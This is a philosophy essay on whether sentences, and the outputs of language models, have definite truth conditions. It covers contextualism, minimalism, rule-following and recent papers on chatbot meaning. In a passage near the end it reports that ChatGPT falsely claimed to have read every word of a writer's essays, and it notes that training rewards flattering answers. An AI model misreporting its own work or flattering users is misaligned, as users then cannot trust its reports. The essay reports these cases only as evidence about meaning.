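Suppose a man making coffee asks whether there is any milk, and his daughter says "There is milk in the refrigerator". A philosopher tries to write down exactly when her remark would be true.

The philosopher rules out a puddle of milk by writing that the refrigerator must contain enough milk for a cup of coffee, in something one can pour from. A carton of sour milk still meets this condition, because the philosopher, like the daughter, took it for granted that the milk was usable.

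In the second round, the philosopher adds that the milk must be fit to drink. But milk a day past its date may be fit to drink in this kitchen and unfit on a hospital ward, so the specification still depends on context, as the original sentence did.

In the third round, the philosopher explains that milk is fit to drink if a healthy adult could drink a cup of it without becoming ill. However, most of the world's adults digest milk sugar poorly, and a cup of fresh milk gives some of them a stomach ache. The explanation doesn't settle whether these people count as healthy or whether a stomach ache counts as illness. A doctor studying digestion and a man sniffing a carton would answer those questions differently. The philosopher wants the man's answer, and needs yet another sentence to say so.

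Let \(S_0\) be the daughter's sentence, and let \(A(S)\) be the assumptions on which the truth conditions of \(S\) depend but which \(S\) does not state. Even if the philosopher managed to state all of them in each round, so that

\[ S_{n+1} = S_n \text{ together with a statement of } A(S_n), \]

the contextualist claims that \(A(S_n)\) would never be empty. This is the contextualist regress.

Recanati (2002), in *The Limits of Expressibility*, finds the reasons for this claim in Searle's examples. Every remark relies on an indefinite number of assumptions, changing them can change its truth conditions, and nobody can state them without relying on more. Searle's customer who orders a steak assumes that the waiter will not deliver it to his house, encase it in concrete or spread it over his head. The linguist Jerrold Katz held the opposite view, that some other sentence could express whatever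 a speaker means in a context without any help from context. On his view, one could replace "Thank God, he's gone" with a sentence saying that the man who just asked a stupid question has left the room. But the meaning of "just" and "the room" would still depend on when and where one said them.

Examples can't prove that *every* sentence relies on unstated assumptions. "1 + 1 = 2" looks like an exception, although Searle thought that even "4 + 5 = 9" depends on a background. If there are exceptions, one could try to define everything else in terms of them. But nobody has done this for sentences about milk, and it is hard to see how to define "suitable for coffee" in arithmetic. Each round of specification also deals with less likely cases than the one before, and the man making coffee would have been satisfied after the first round, or at most the second. So even if the regress rules out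 a complete specification, an incomplete one may be enough.

### What follows from the regress

The regress by itself supports only the conclusion that no complete statement of truth conditions exists. It does not support the conclusion that nobody grasps definite truth conditions, or that there are none to grasp. Even the lack of a complete statement is compatible with being able to state any particular assumption once somebody has noticed it. According to Recanati, nobody can state all the assumptions at the same time.

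One can conclude that nobody grasps definite truth conditions only by also assuming that grasping them means being able to state them in full, or at least having a full statement somewhere in the mind. Dummett's regress was already a reason to reject that assumption. The man making coffee may never have thought about puddles of milk, but if he opens the refrigerator and sees one, he will say at once that there isn't any milk.

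To conclude from the regress that there are no definite truth conditions, one must assume that conditions are definite only if somebody could state or grasp them. Sets of whole numbers are a counterexample. A language with a finite alphabet has no more finite descriptions than there are whole numbers, and Georg Cantor proved that there are more sets of whole numbers than whole numbers. Most of these sets therefore have no description in the language, but they are still definite, because each number is either in a given set or not. This shows only that truth conditions could be definite without being specifiable, and something would still have to make them definite.

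Travis thinks the occasion on which someone calls a squash ball round settles whether it counts as round. The meaning of "round" does not decide this, but he denies that there is therefore no fact of the matter. If there were none, nobody could speak truly or falsely in calling such a ball round, but Alf spoke truly and Jones spoke falsely. The same problem would arise for balls that nobody has hit. Travis says most squash balls at rest probably have a dent where the dot is, so they too count as round on some occasions and not on others.

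This defends truth conditions definite enough for the remark at hand, but does not prove that they settle every possible case. Friedrich Waismann, whose work influenced Recanati, held that ordinary words for things in the world have an "open texture", because nobody has settled in advance how to apply them in all conceivable circumstances. The daughter's remark is false if there is only a puddle and true if there is a fresh, full carton. If the carton holds two spoonfuls and her father sometimes takes one and sometimes four, there may be no answer. A remark can have such gaps and still be plainly true or false most of the time.

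### Ways to stop the regress

Searle's answer to the regress begins with an example from Wittgenstein. A drawing of a man on a slope can show him climbing up or sliding down backwards. Adding an arrow helps only someone who knows how to read arrows, and a written key to the arrow would also need a reader. Searle concluded that at some point people must rely on an ability rather than another explanation. He called the skills and practices involved the Background, and insisted that they are not representations. People who put cups on tables rely on the tables being solid, usually without thinking about it. Likewise, the daughter and her father know how to make coffee, so they don't need a theory of which milk is suitable.

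Searle thereby accepts that no statement can be complete and explains how people can understand each other anyway. Recanati agrees that skills are important but thinks Searle has left the main thing unexplained, which is why the conventions of English don't give words fixed conditions of application. If they gave "milk" such conditions, the stuff in the refrigerator would either meet them or not, and nobody would need any further skill to interpret the word.

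Recanati's answer belongs to an approach he calls truth-conditional pragmatics. On this approach, context helps determine what a speaker literally says, and its influence extends well beyond words such as "I". A child learns a word by observing situations in which other people use it, and they correct her when she misapplies it. She ends up with a collection of situations, which Recanati calls source-situations, rather than a list of conditions. Later she applies the word to a new situation if it resembles the source-situations in the respects that matter at the time.

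Which respects of similarity matter can change easily. Recanati takes an example from the psychologist Amos Tversky, in which people judge whether Sweden or Hungary is more like Austria. If the list also includes Poland, they group Poland with Hungary and choose Sweden. If it includes Norway instead, they group Norway with Sweden and choose Hungary. Similarly, a plastic lemon may count as a lemon in a shop that sells wax and plastic fruit.

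This explains why the philosopher's list never ends. The kitchens in which a child learned the word "milk" had indefinitely many features, including gravity, and removing any one of them could matter on some occasion. But people must still use judgment for the hardest part, which is deciding which resemblances are relevant. That depends on the topic, the speakers' concerns and the alternatives in view, and the account includes no rule for getting from these to an answer. The account also needs an explanation of how two people who learned "milk" in different kitchens can say the same thing, and correction by others must be a large part of it.

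Minimalists such as Emma Borg, Herman Cappelen and Ernie Lepore reject the first step of the regress. On their view, a sentence has the same truth conditions on every occasion, unless it contains one of a few words such as "I" and "here". "There is milk in the refrigerator" is true if and only if there is milk in the refrigerator, and a puddle of milk is milk. The man making coffee has therefore been told something true, though it doesn't help him. Lepore and Cappelen name Searle and Travis as the philosophers who explicitly hold the opposing view, that meaning and the familiar contextual factors together do not fix truth conditions. In Lepore and Cappelen's opinion, a theory of meaning does not have to explain what it takes for something to be milk, or to be in a refrigerator. Beek (2009), in *Truth-Theoretic Contextualism*, notes that they assign such considerations to "metaphysics".

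Minimalists hold that a sentence has definite truth conditions, but they state them by repeating the sentence. When asked for an informative specification, they either decline or start the philosopher's list. A minimalist can therefore agree that no complete and informative statement of the truth conditions exists. Contextualists object that this view leaves so little of meaning that it hardly helps to explain how people communicate.

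Searle thought nobody could understand "John cut the sun" without some further story. Borg, defending minimalism, argues that a competent speaker knows the sentence is true just in case John stands in the cutting relation to the sun. It is false if nothing he does affects the sun, and true if he somehow severs its mass. Beyer objects first that "cut" does not pick out a single relation apart from the sentences in which people use it, just as "open" picks out different kinds of action with hands and with doors. He also objects to Borg's example, because if John caused an explosion that broke the sun in half, he would not have *cut* it. The second objection is easier to assess and seems right, but it refutes only Borg's description of the case. She could say that the truth condition is that John cut the sun, without describing what that would involve.

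### Producers and consumers

Beyer nevertheless keeps Borg's distinction between knowing which proposition someone has stated and knowing how to find out whether it is true. He connects it with Gareth Evans's distinction between producers and consumers of a name. Producers of the name "Livingstone" know Livingstone, can recognise him, and keep the name in use for him. Consumers have only heard of him and pick up the name from people who already use it, but they can refer to him even after everyone who knew him has died.

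Beyer extends this to sentences in general. The producers of a sentence know what it would take to verify it and how to obey the corresponding order. Consumers lack this know-how, but they can grasp the sentence's literal content, and even pass on knowledge with it, because they belong to the same community and stand in the right relation to the producers. Consumers need shared social practices, but only producers need the individual skills in Searle's Background. Unlike Borg, Beyer holds that a sentence with no producers, past or present, has no definite truth conditions. For example, "Bill opened the sun" expresses no clear content, even though its words are meaningful, because no one has ever had a practice of opening the sun.

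On this view, a person can believe what she cannot specify, and her belief is no vaguer than anyone else's. The regress remains for the community as a whole, because nobody can put the producers' know-how fully into words. Beyer admits that anyone who accepts Searle's hypothesis without restriction must reject this view, and he does not claim to have settled which is right.

The distinction doesn't help much with the milk example either. A patient can defer to doctors about arthritis, and chemists can say whether the puddle is milk. But no expert is better qualified than the man and his daughter to judge whether the puddle counts as "milk in the refrigerator" when somebody wants coffee.

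### The rule-following regress

Saul Kripke drew a more drastic conclusion from a regress that he found in Wittgenstein. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), he asks you to imagine that you have never added numbers as large as 57. You now work out 68 + 57 and get 125. A sceptic suggests that you have misunderstood your own past usage, and that by "plus" you always meant "quus":

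\[ x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x \text{ and } y \text{ are both less than } 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \]

If so, you should have answered 5. Every sum you have ever done fits both hypotheses. You might reply that you learned to add by counting two heaps together, but the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way, and then do the same to whatever words you use to explain "count".

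In both regresses, a person tries to fix how some words apply by adding more words, which turn out to need fixing as well. But the contextualist takes the meaning of "milk" for granted and asks what a speaker says with it on an occasion, while Kripke's sceptic asks what makes it the case that a word has one meaning and not another. The sceptic also sets out to show that there is no such fact, even in arithmetic, where contextualism is least plausible, so he has to argue that nothing in your past behaviour, your mind or your dispositions could be that fact.

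Kripke's argument about dispositions is a problem for Searle, because the Background consists largely of dispositions and know-how. A person may be disposed to answer "125" when asked for 68 + 57, but people are also disposed to make mistakes, so being disposed to give an answer does not make it correct. A man who habitually fails to notice that his milk is sour is disposed to call it suitable for coffee, and he is still wrong. Searle therefore needs something to distinguish exercising a skill well from exercising it badly.

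Kripke's Wittgenstein gives up the search for a fact about the individual and looks to the community, whose members accept some answers and correct others. Recanati's account of learning also relies on correction by the community. Philosophers dispute whether communal agreement is enough, since a whole community can presumably make a mistake. Wittgenstein himself wrote that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, and many readers think he was rejecting the sceptic's demand rather than trying to meet it.

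### From sentences to thoughts

All the examples so far concern words, and the question about belief is whether thoughts depend on context in the same way. Searle argued that they do. The belief that Bill cut the grass, on his view, has truth conditions only against a background, and so does the visual experience of a house. Someone who thinks she is on a film set, where the buildings are only façades, has an experience with different truth conditions, and the house may even look different to her.

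Recanati objects that beliefs differ from sentences in a basic way. The meaning of "Cut the grass" can stay the same while a change in the background changes what counts as obeying it. But the order to mow the grass and the order to slice it are two orders, and the belief that Bill mowed the grass is a different belief from the belief that he sliced it. If the truth conditions change, so does the belief. Context-dependence requires something that stays the same while the conditions vary, and Recanati can find nothing in belief that does. A brain state could stay the same. Searle imagined a prehistoric hunter with the same neural configuration as Jimmy Carter when Carter wanted to run for president, and said that the hunter could not have had that desire. But a brain state carries content, as ink marks do, and is not itself a layer of content like the meaning of a sentence.

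Recanati's point is correct if one identifies beliefs by their truth conditions. It doesn't follow that those conditions are definite in every case, or that the believer could state them. A person may have a belief whose truth conditions determine whether it is true of a full carton but not whether it is true of two spoonfuls.

Jerry Fodor defended a stronger claim in *Language, Thought and Compositionality* (2001). Sentences leave out much of what speakers have in mind, and hearers work out the rest. But a thought cannot be inexplicit about its own content, because there is nothing more to it for anyone to work out. According to Fodor, the speaker who says "There's milk in the refrigerator" to the coffee drinker and to the cleaner expresses two different thoughts in the same words, and each thought has its own truth conditions. This fits his view that beliefs are sentences in an inner language.

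In *Unshadowed Thought* (2000), Travis argued that no representation, in words or in the mind, settles in advance how to apply it in all circumstances. If a woman glances into the refrigerator in the morning and comes to believe that there is milk in it, before anyone has mentioned coffee or cleaning, her belief does not obviously already include or exclude puddles of milk. If she believes it by having a mental sentence made up of concepts such as MILK and IN, the question Travis asked about the words also arises for these concepts. If the mental sentence contains further concepts to settle that question, the same question arises for them.

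Fodor had a reply, since he thought a concept such as MILK gets its content from its causal connections with milk and not from a list of conditions. But that makes him a minimalist about thoughts. On that view, the woman's belief is true if there is a puddle of milk, and her expectation that she can have milk in her coffee must be a further belief. This may be right, but she still can't specify informatively what would make either belief true, and the concept of having *enough* milk seems to depend on circumstances as much as the word "enough" does.

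Memory also raises the problem. Kirkpatrick's *Contextualism preserved* discusses an argument by John Hawthorne and Timothy Williamson that begins with a simple model in which people believe things by storing English sentences in a "belief box". Suppose you hear in a conversation about jockeys that John is tall, and store "John is tall". A year later, in a conversation about basketball players, the stored sentence expresses something false. Storing "John is tall for a jockey" only partly solves this, because the average height of jockeys varies from place to place and over time. You may also have forgotten, or never known, which comparison the first speaker had in mind. Hawthorne and Williamson use such difficulties to argue against some kinds of contextualism. Kirkpatrick attributes the difficulties to the belief box model, and prefers an account in the tradition of Stalnaker and David Lewis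 that does not treat beliefs as stored sentences.

### The parity point

If the regress applies to thoughts, it applies to human thoughts. A woman can believe that there is milk in her refrigerator even though neither she nor anyone else can completely state the truth conditions of her belief. So a person can believe a proposition whose truth conditions cannot be completely specified, and without a further premise, the regress does not show that an AI system cannot.

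A critic could accept that people, too, believe nothing definite. The critic would then need another explanation of why we can predict so well from "She thinks there's milk" that she will not buy any. Even with one, the critic would have given up the claim that AI systems are worse off than people.

If the regress established the stronger conclusion that nobody grasps definite truth conditions, or that there are none, that conclusion would apply to people too. Anyone who wants to use the regress against AI systems alone would have to explain how people escape it in a way that AI systems cannot.

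People may be able to stop the regress in ways that AI systems cannot. If Fodor is right, human sentences get definite content from the thoughts behind them, and a system that produced the same sentences without thoughts would lack that source of content. If Searle is right, practical skills stop the regress for people, and whether AI systems have anything like a Background is a separate question. On Beyer's account, consumers stop it by belonging to a community that includes producers. Claims that AI systems differ from people in any of these ways need evidence about those systems, which the regress does not provide.

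## Can an AI system's words and states have definite truth conditions?

Intention might be one of these differences. People usually mean something in particular by an ambiguous or context-dependent sentence. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that this is what gives the sentence a definite content on that occasion. They hold that language models have no such intentions, so when the household assistant outputs "There is milk in the refrigerator", the sentence is neither true nor false and has no literal meaning at all. Their argument has two premises:

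1. A sentence has a literal meaning on an occasion only if whoever produces it has suitable intentions to communicate.
2. Language models have no such intentions.
3. Therefore, the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

### A bat in the window and a tall boy

In their main example, a speaker called Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window". English has two words spelled "bat", one for a flying mammal and one for a piece of sports equipment, so the sentence can express two propositions with different truth conditions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say it expresses whichever one Sita intends. Suppose she thinks she sees the animal, but the thing in the window is a cricket bat. Everyone else can see this and takes her to be talking about the cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge her statement false. If so, her intention determined what she said, even though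 her listeners had good reason to understand her differently.

Sita also says "Malik is quite tall" about a five-year-old boy she babysits, who is 130 centimetres tall. The average for his age is between 102 and 109 centimetres, so her remark is true if she is comparing him with other five-year-olds and false if she is comparing him with people in general. The word "tall" leaves the comparison open, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that her intention supplies it. They think the speaker's intention also settles what a pronoun refers to. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", most readers will assume that Maya wore the glasses, but readers who know that Sita needs her red glasses to see far away may assume that Sita did.

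The argument applies even to a sentence with no ambiguous or context-dependent words, because any string of letters could belong to infinitely many possible languages, and conventions vary even within English. In Britain, but not in Canada, "boot" can mean the storage space of a car. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that a speaker's intention determines which conventions apply. This doesn't mean that people can use words however they like. In Toronto, Sita cannot say "There is something in the boot" to mean that there is something in the car, because she has no reason to expect anyone to understand her.

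Most speakers never think about conventions, and small children have no concept of one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye therefore require only implicit intentions. An implicit intention to say something consists in having a thought with that content which explains what one says. Suppose Sita has one concept for bats that are animals and another for bats that are sports equipment. If her belief that there is an animal in the window leads her to say "A bat is stuck in the window", then she implicitly intends to say that there is an animal there.

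### Do language models lack these intentions?

Before a model processes a text, a program divides it into tokens, which are common strings of characters, often only parts of words, and gives each kind of token a number. "Bat" gets the same number whether the writer meant the animal or the sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that the information needed to tell the two meanings apart is missing from the start. They add that engineers use the same kind of network for proteins and brain scans, and that nothing in the numbers indicates that they stand for words.

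After the first step, however, the networks behind today's chatbots compute a new encoding for each occurrence of a word, based on the words around it, as Stone and Stojnić (2026) explain in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*. During training, the encodings of "racket" near "tennis" and "serve" move away from those near "din" and "banging", because separating them improves the model's predictions. Stone and Stojnić cite studies by Coenen and colleagues (2019) and by Garí Soler and Apidianaki (2021), which found evidence that BERT, an early language model, encodes such differences of meaning. The single number for "bat" is therefore no reason to think that models lack an internal state that distinguishes the animal from the cricket bat, though such a state may not be a concept of either.

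Hattiangadi and Schoubye also compare how Sita and a language model would answer someone who asks how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University. Sita understands the question, remembers that the F train goes to West 4th Street, and says so. A model calculates the probability of each possible next token, selects one partly at random, and repeats the process. Its training rewards only correct token predictions, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that if it intends anything, it intends to predict tokens. But Herrmann and Levinstein's point about evolution applies here too, because what training rewards does not determine how a system achieves it. A model might predict travel advice well partly because it has some internal map of the subway.

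The random selection can also lead a model to give contradictory answers to the same question. That is a reason to doubt that the model has a settled belief, but a weaker reason to think that its answers mean nothing. A person who says on Monday that the F train stops at West 4th Street and denies it on Tuesday has made a meaningful statement both times.

Stone and Stojnić nevertheless agree that chatbots probably do not intend to communicate. Developers tune a chatbot to produce the outputs that score best with human raters, or with a program that imitates them. This scoring need not favour outputs that express one particular proposition. For example, it might favour answers that begin with "Yes", whatever that implies about the user's question. On some theories, intending something also requires committing to it and no longer considering alternatives, and it is unclear that chatbots do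 this. For these reasons they accept the second premise, but they reject the first.

If chatbot outputs are meaningless, we need to explain how people learn things from them. Suppose someone asks whether any mammals can fly, and a chatbot outputs "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly". According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, there is no fact about which kind of bat this refers to. The reader assumes it refers to the animal, because the answer would otherwise be irrelevant, and in effect pretends that a competent speaker wrote it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the result "ersatz" meaning and accept that people can gain knowledge from it. They rely on it themselves when they cite ChatGPT for the average height of five-year-old boys.

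### Words with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, had already defended a more generous view. They imagine ants whose trail in the sand happens to look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a logic student, Luke, who sends a friend the same words. The ants' trail means nothing, but Luke's message is a false statement about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved that arithmetic is incomplete. The only sentence Luke has ever read about Peano contained the same mistake, so if his word "Peano" referred to whoever fits his beliefs, it would refer to Gödel.

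Luke's word is connected to Peano by its history, since he took it from a writer, who took it from other people, and so on back to Peano. Putnam's example of elms and beeches supports the same externalist conclusion, that a speaker's words can refer to something the speaker cannot identify. Critics of language models often say that a model receives only strings of symbols, and that the arrangement of symbols cannot determine what they are about. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that these strings also have histories, because people wrote them about actual mathematicians and actual apples. This is true whether or not the model has access to that history.

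They think the important question is whether a model belongs to a community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano. They leave this open, but find the obvious reasons for saying no unconvincing. Membership may require drawing some of the inferences other members draw, such as that an elm is a tree, but language models are good at learning connections between words.

Their last example is Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber and knows the world only through a screen that displays text and sends his replies. If he learned to write "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", most people would think he was referring to Peano. The example supports the claim that isolation from the world does not prevent reference. It is less helpful on the question of intentions, because Izzy is a human being and some of his messages, such as "Get me out of here!", seem to express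 intentions.

### Does borrowing a word take an intention?

Saul Kripke, who did much to establish the historical account of names, added in *Naming and Necessity* (1980) that people who pick up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark has no such intention. Putnam's speakers also seem to intend "beech" to refer to whatever tree the experts use it for. If deferring to other people takes an intention, a word's history is not enough, and the argument against language models could be made again on the ground that they lack this intention.

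Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any intention required for a word to refer must be very slight. Luke intends "Peano" to refer to whoever proved that arithmetic is incomplete, but the word still refers to Peano, so his intention does not fix what it refers to. Children use names successfully without explicitly thinking about reference or their community. At most, reference could require an implicit intention to use the word as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim that models have this intention, but they warn against holding models to a higher standard than children.

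Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that the intention can be implicit. But they object that a general intention to speak as others do cannot determine which kind of bat the word "bat" refers to, since English speakers use it for both. They also think that even deferring to someone about Peano requires a concept of Peano, which is acquired by hearing or reading the name. They deny that models acquire concepts.

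They make a similar objection to Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who argued in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) that a name used by an AI system can refer to the main causal source of the information the system received in training. Millions of people are called Muhammad. If a model has only one encoding of the name, perhaps none of them is its main source, or perhaps the main source is a famous boxer, so that a bank's model telling a customer named Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer. This is a problem for a theory that considers only training, but the customer's name reaches the model through the bank's records, and its history there traces back to the customer.

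Stone and Stojnić deny that people need the intention either. Suppose someone means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but, by a slip of the tongue, says "Rats belong to the family Felidae". She has said something false about rats, and would lose the point in a quiz, although she never intended to use the word "rats". Stone and Stojnić argue that the word a person produces depends on which item in her mental vocabulary became active and led to the sound. The item's history determines which English word it is, and that word has its conventional meaning.

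On this account, the aardvark's owner has coined a new name that looks like the old one. That is why nobody can read "Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo, and needs a bath" as about the emperor in the first half and the aardvark in the second. If so, Kripke's example shows that people can start a new use of a name, but not that continuing the old use takes an intention.

The account can also explain why Sita spoke falsely about the thing in the window. Her thought of the animal activated the word for it. Both sides can explain that example, so it doesn't help to decide between them. The slip of the tongue is more useful and favours Stone and Stojnić. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that the speaker intended to speak English, and that this gave "rats" its meaning. But they would then have to accept that a general intention can fix the meaning of a particular word even when the speaker's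 specific intention was different.

Stone and Stojnić hold that a chatbot's outputs are English sentences much as a chess program's outputs are chess moves. The program need not intend to follow the rules, as long as its designers built it to act in accordance with them. One might object that the program's outputs count as moves only because people made it to play chess. If so, a chatbot's output could have real meaning that still derives entirely from people.

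### Copying meaning and creating it

Lederman and Mahowald (2024) develop that possibility in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* They start from the psychologist Alison Gopnik's proposal that language models are a technology for passing on culture, like libraries and printing presses. A photocopied page of a biography refers to Shakespeare because the biography's author did, even if the page was copied by accident. But a language model often produces sentences that nobody has written before, so their meaning cannot come from copying whole sentences.

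Lederman and Mahowald approach the problem through simpler programs. One program picks words at random from human texts. Each word keeps its meaning, but if the program happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole is not meaningful, because the words were combined by accident. A second program takes a sentence written by a person and replaces the names in it. It might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is new, meaningful and false. Its structure, like its words, comes from human text, and the program reliably preserves that structure.

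Lederman and Mahowald propose that language models preserve intelligibility. Models trained on intelligible texts produce intelligible texts, and models trained on gibberish would presumably produce gibberish. Models do not preserve the structure of any one sentence, and producing grammatical sentences would not be enough, because a sentence can be grammatical nonsense, such as "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail."

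Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with a thought experiment about a community whose language has the same grammar as English but wildly different meanings. They stipulate that the community's texts have the same statistical patterns as ours, so a model trained on them would have the same weights and produce the same outputs. They conclude that models respond only to the statistics. But the community's texts would make as much sense to their readers as ours do to us, and Lederman and Mahowald's claim is about what would happen if the texts stopped making sense, not if their meanings changed. Externalists also expect the same internal workings to go with different meanings. On Twin Earth, for example, people just like us use "water" for a different substance.

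Lederman and Mahowald doubt that copying explains everything. They asked GPT-4, a model released in 2023, to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person, and state true facts about them. GPT-4 wrote that "Marion Starlight" published a famous pamphlet defending the third estate, belonged to the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald take the name to refer to Robespierre. Presumably nobody had called him that before, so the name's reference cannot come from earlier uses of it. A harder task would be to draw a new picture out of keyboard characters, name its parts and describe them. Lederman and Mahowald consider what would follow if models can do this, but they don't claim to have shown that models can.

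The reference may come from other people's intentions. Lederman and Mahowald doubt that it comes from the raters who help to train a model, because models without that training can probably do the task too. They also don't think it comes from the developers, who might have built the same model only to measure how probable sentences are. The user may have intended the new name to refer to somebody, but a random word generator could have produced the same prompt by chance. They find an appeal to the reader more promising, although it requires explaining why words formed by the wind mean nothing even when someone can read them.

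The remaining explanation is that the model itself intended the name for Robespierre. Lederman and Mahowald argue that anyone with some confidence in interpretationism should treat this as evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions, because attributing them explains the output simply and predicts how the model would answer further questions. Stone and Stojnić disagree. They think that if a friend tried to describe Paul Barras, another revolutionary, but misremembered the facts and wrote a similar description, the text would still be about Robespierre. So they see no need to credit the model with an intention.

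Both pairs of authors treat the description as more definite than it is. The famous pamphlet on the third estate was by the abbé Sieyès, who survived the Revolution. Saint-Just also sat on the Committee of Public Safety and died on the same day as Robespierre. Robespierre may be the best match, but if the model had no particular person in mind, it was the reader who chose him. One could continue the same conversation many times, asking each time who Marion Starlight is. Varied answers would count against a settled intention. Even if they all named Robespierre, the model might be working out the best match from the text, as a reader does.

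### Can training and a prompt do the work of a Background?

Even if a model's words have their ordinary meanings, something else must determine a context-dependent sentence's truth conditions each time it is used. Searle argues that for people, this is the Background, a set of skills and practices that are not mentally represented. Training also gives a language model abilities that nobody wrote down as rules, and the prompt provides information about the context.

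Hattiangadi and Schoubye concede part of this. They say the meaning of "tall" in a model's output is indeterminate unless the output takes its comparison from the user's prompt. But most of a chatbot's outputs are replies to prompts. If a parent writes that her five-year-old is 130 centimetres tall and asks whether that is tall for his age, the comparison is as clear in the reply as it was in Sita's remark. It is then hard to see why a question about flying mammals cannot settle the meaning of "bat" in the answer. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say that taking a comparison from a prompt also requires an intention, but this would remove their exception for "tall".

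Stone and Stojnić think rules of language determine much of what is usually attributed to speakers' intentions. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", the pronoun refers to Phil if Liz was reacting to the tickling, and to Stanley if the sentence lists two things that happened to Stanley. They think the connection between the clauses determines which person is most prominent, and the pronoun refers to the most prominent person who fits it.

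To show that this is more than a guess about the speaker's intention, they use an example from the linguist Andrew Kehler: "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her". People find this odd, and take the speaker to have used the wrong pronoun for Reagan. If hearers simply looked for the most sensible intention, they would easily understand "her" as Thatcher. (With a strong stress on "her" they can, but Stone and Stojnić say that the stress changes how the clauses are connected.)

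In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg published a conversation in which she asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It told her to send "those pieces" and later claimed to have read every word of them. Stone and Stojnić point out that we can call this claim false only because we know the words referred to her essays. The earlier conversation had established what they referred to, although the chatbot had not retrieved the essays and no engineer had planned the reference.

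Pronouns are a relatively easy case. Stone and Stojnić argue that similar rules govern context-dependent expressions in general, but say that much work remains, for instance on standards for vague words. It is hard to imagine a rule that determines from the preceding sentences whether a puddle counts as milk. In Travis's cleaning example, there may be no preceding sentences, and the relevant fact is that somebody has just cleaned the refrigerator. Anyone in the kitchen can see this, but the household assistant has the information only if its notes or camera descriptions include it.

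A model can sometimes avoid having to choose. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, consider prompts that people might write in several different situations. In a simplified version of their notation, let \(p(h)\) be the prompt that a person in situation \(h\) writes, and let \(T(h)\) be the set of propositions that a well-informed person could draw from reliable sources in that situation. If an answer to prompt \(c\) is to be safe whatever the user's situation, every proposition it expresses must belong to

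\[ \bigcap_{h\,:\,p(h)=c} T(h), \]

the set of propositions that are acceptable in all the situations in which someone would write \(c\). Suppose the prompt is "Is there milk in the refrigerator?" and the refrigerator contains only a puddle. A plain "Yes" suits the person who has been cleaning, and a plain "No" suits the person who wants coffee. "There is a small puddle at the bottom, but no carton" suits both. The assistant could also ask why the person wants to know. Either response would be useful in the kitchen, but neither would show that the assistant can tell which standard applies.

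Floridi and colleagues argue that language models have no direct access to the world and depend on content that people have already connected with it. On this view, a text-trained model knows about milk for coffee from what people have written, while the man in the kitchen has poured milk and tasted it when it was sour. This difference matters if the Background consists partly of bodily skills, but it matters less if the model only has to separate cases in which people would say "There's milk" from cases in which they wouldn't.

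Kripke's problem about dispositions also applies to models, because being disposed to use a word a certain way does not make that use correct. People correct one another's mistakes, and human feedback in training might provide a similar standard for models. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière think models can achieve reference through such feedback because it transmits a standard directed at the truth. Lederman and Mahowald discuss this proposal and object that models without this feedback also seem to produce meaningful text. Stone and Stojnić worry that raters often prefer answers that agree with their own mistakes.

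The raters' standard is therefore a poor guide to truth, though it may still be a good guide to what words mean. A rater who likes hearing that her essay is stunning uses "stunning" in the ordinary way. The assistant's owners can also correct it directly. If they tell it that a puddle does not count when they ask for milk, it can write this in its notes and follow it next time. Testing could show whether it would then also reject two spoonfuls in a carton without another correction.

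### From the words to the state behind them

Even if Stone and Stojnić are right that the assistant's report has the ordinary truth conditions of an English sentence, the assistant need not believe anything. They say themselves that a mindless program could produce meaningful text by stitching together passages written by people. A photocopier can produce "There is milk in the refrigerator" with no belief about milk. Likewise, the sentence in the assistant's notes may be true or false in English while the state that controls the grocery order has different content or none.

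The assistant could still have beliefs even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye were right about its words. A toddler can want milk before she can say so. Likewise, a system could have an internal state that represents the milk correctly or incorrectly, even if the sentences it printed meant nothing.

What a person says can also differ from what they believe even when both have definite truth conditions. Stone and Stojnić imagine a doctor who believes that his patient Mary needs her medication at six o'clock. He looks at his watch, points to Room 9 and tells a nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours". But his watch stopped an hour ago, at four, and Mary has swapped rooms with Jane. The nurse follows his instructions by giving Jane the medication at seven, though he believed nothing about Jane or seven o'clock. Someone who reads an assistant's report as a direct statement of its belief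 could similarly get the belief wrong.

The argument from missing intentions is also of limited use for deciding whether a system has beliefs. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's definition, the assistant intends to say that there is milk if a thought with that content explains its report. To show that it has no such intention, they must show that no such thought explains the report. But we wanted to know whether the assistant has thoughts of this kind, including the belief that there is milk. It would be circular to infer that the assistant has no belief about the milk because its words are meaningless, and that its words are meaningless because it has no thought about the milk.

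Hattiangadi and Schoubye avoid this circularity. Their conclusion is about words, and they support the second premise with separate claims about tokens, training and random selection. But their conclusion that the outputs are meaningless adds nothing to the case against belief. If the separate claims showed that models have no contentful thoughts, they would count against belief directly. If they don't show this, and the claim about the single number for "bat" does not, a conclusion that rests on them can't show it either.

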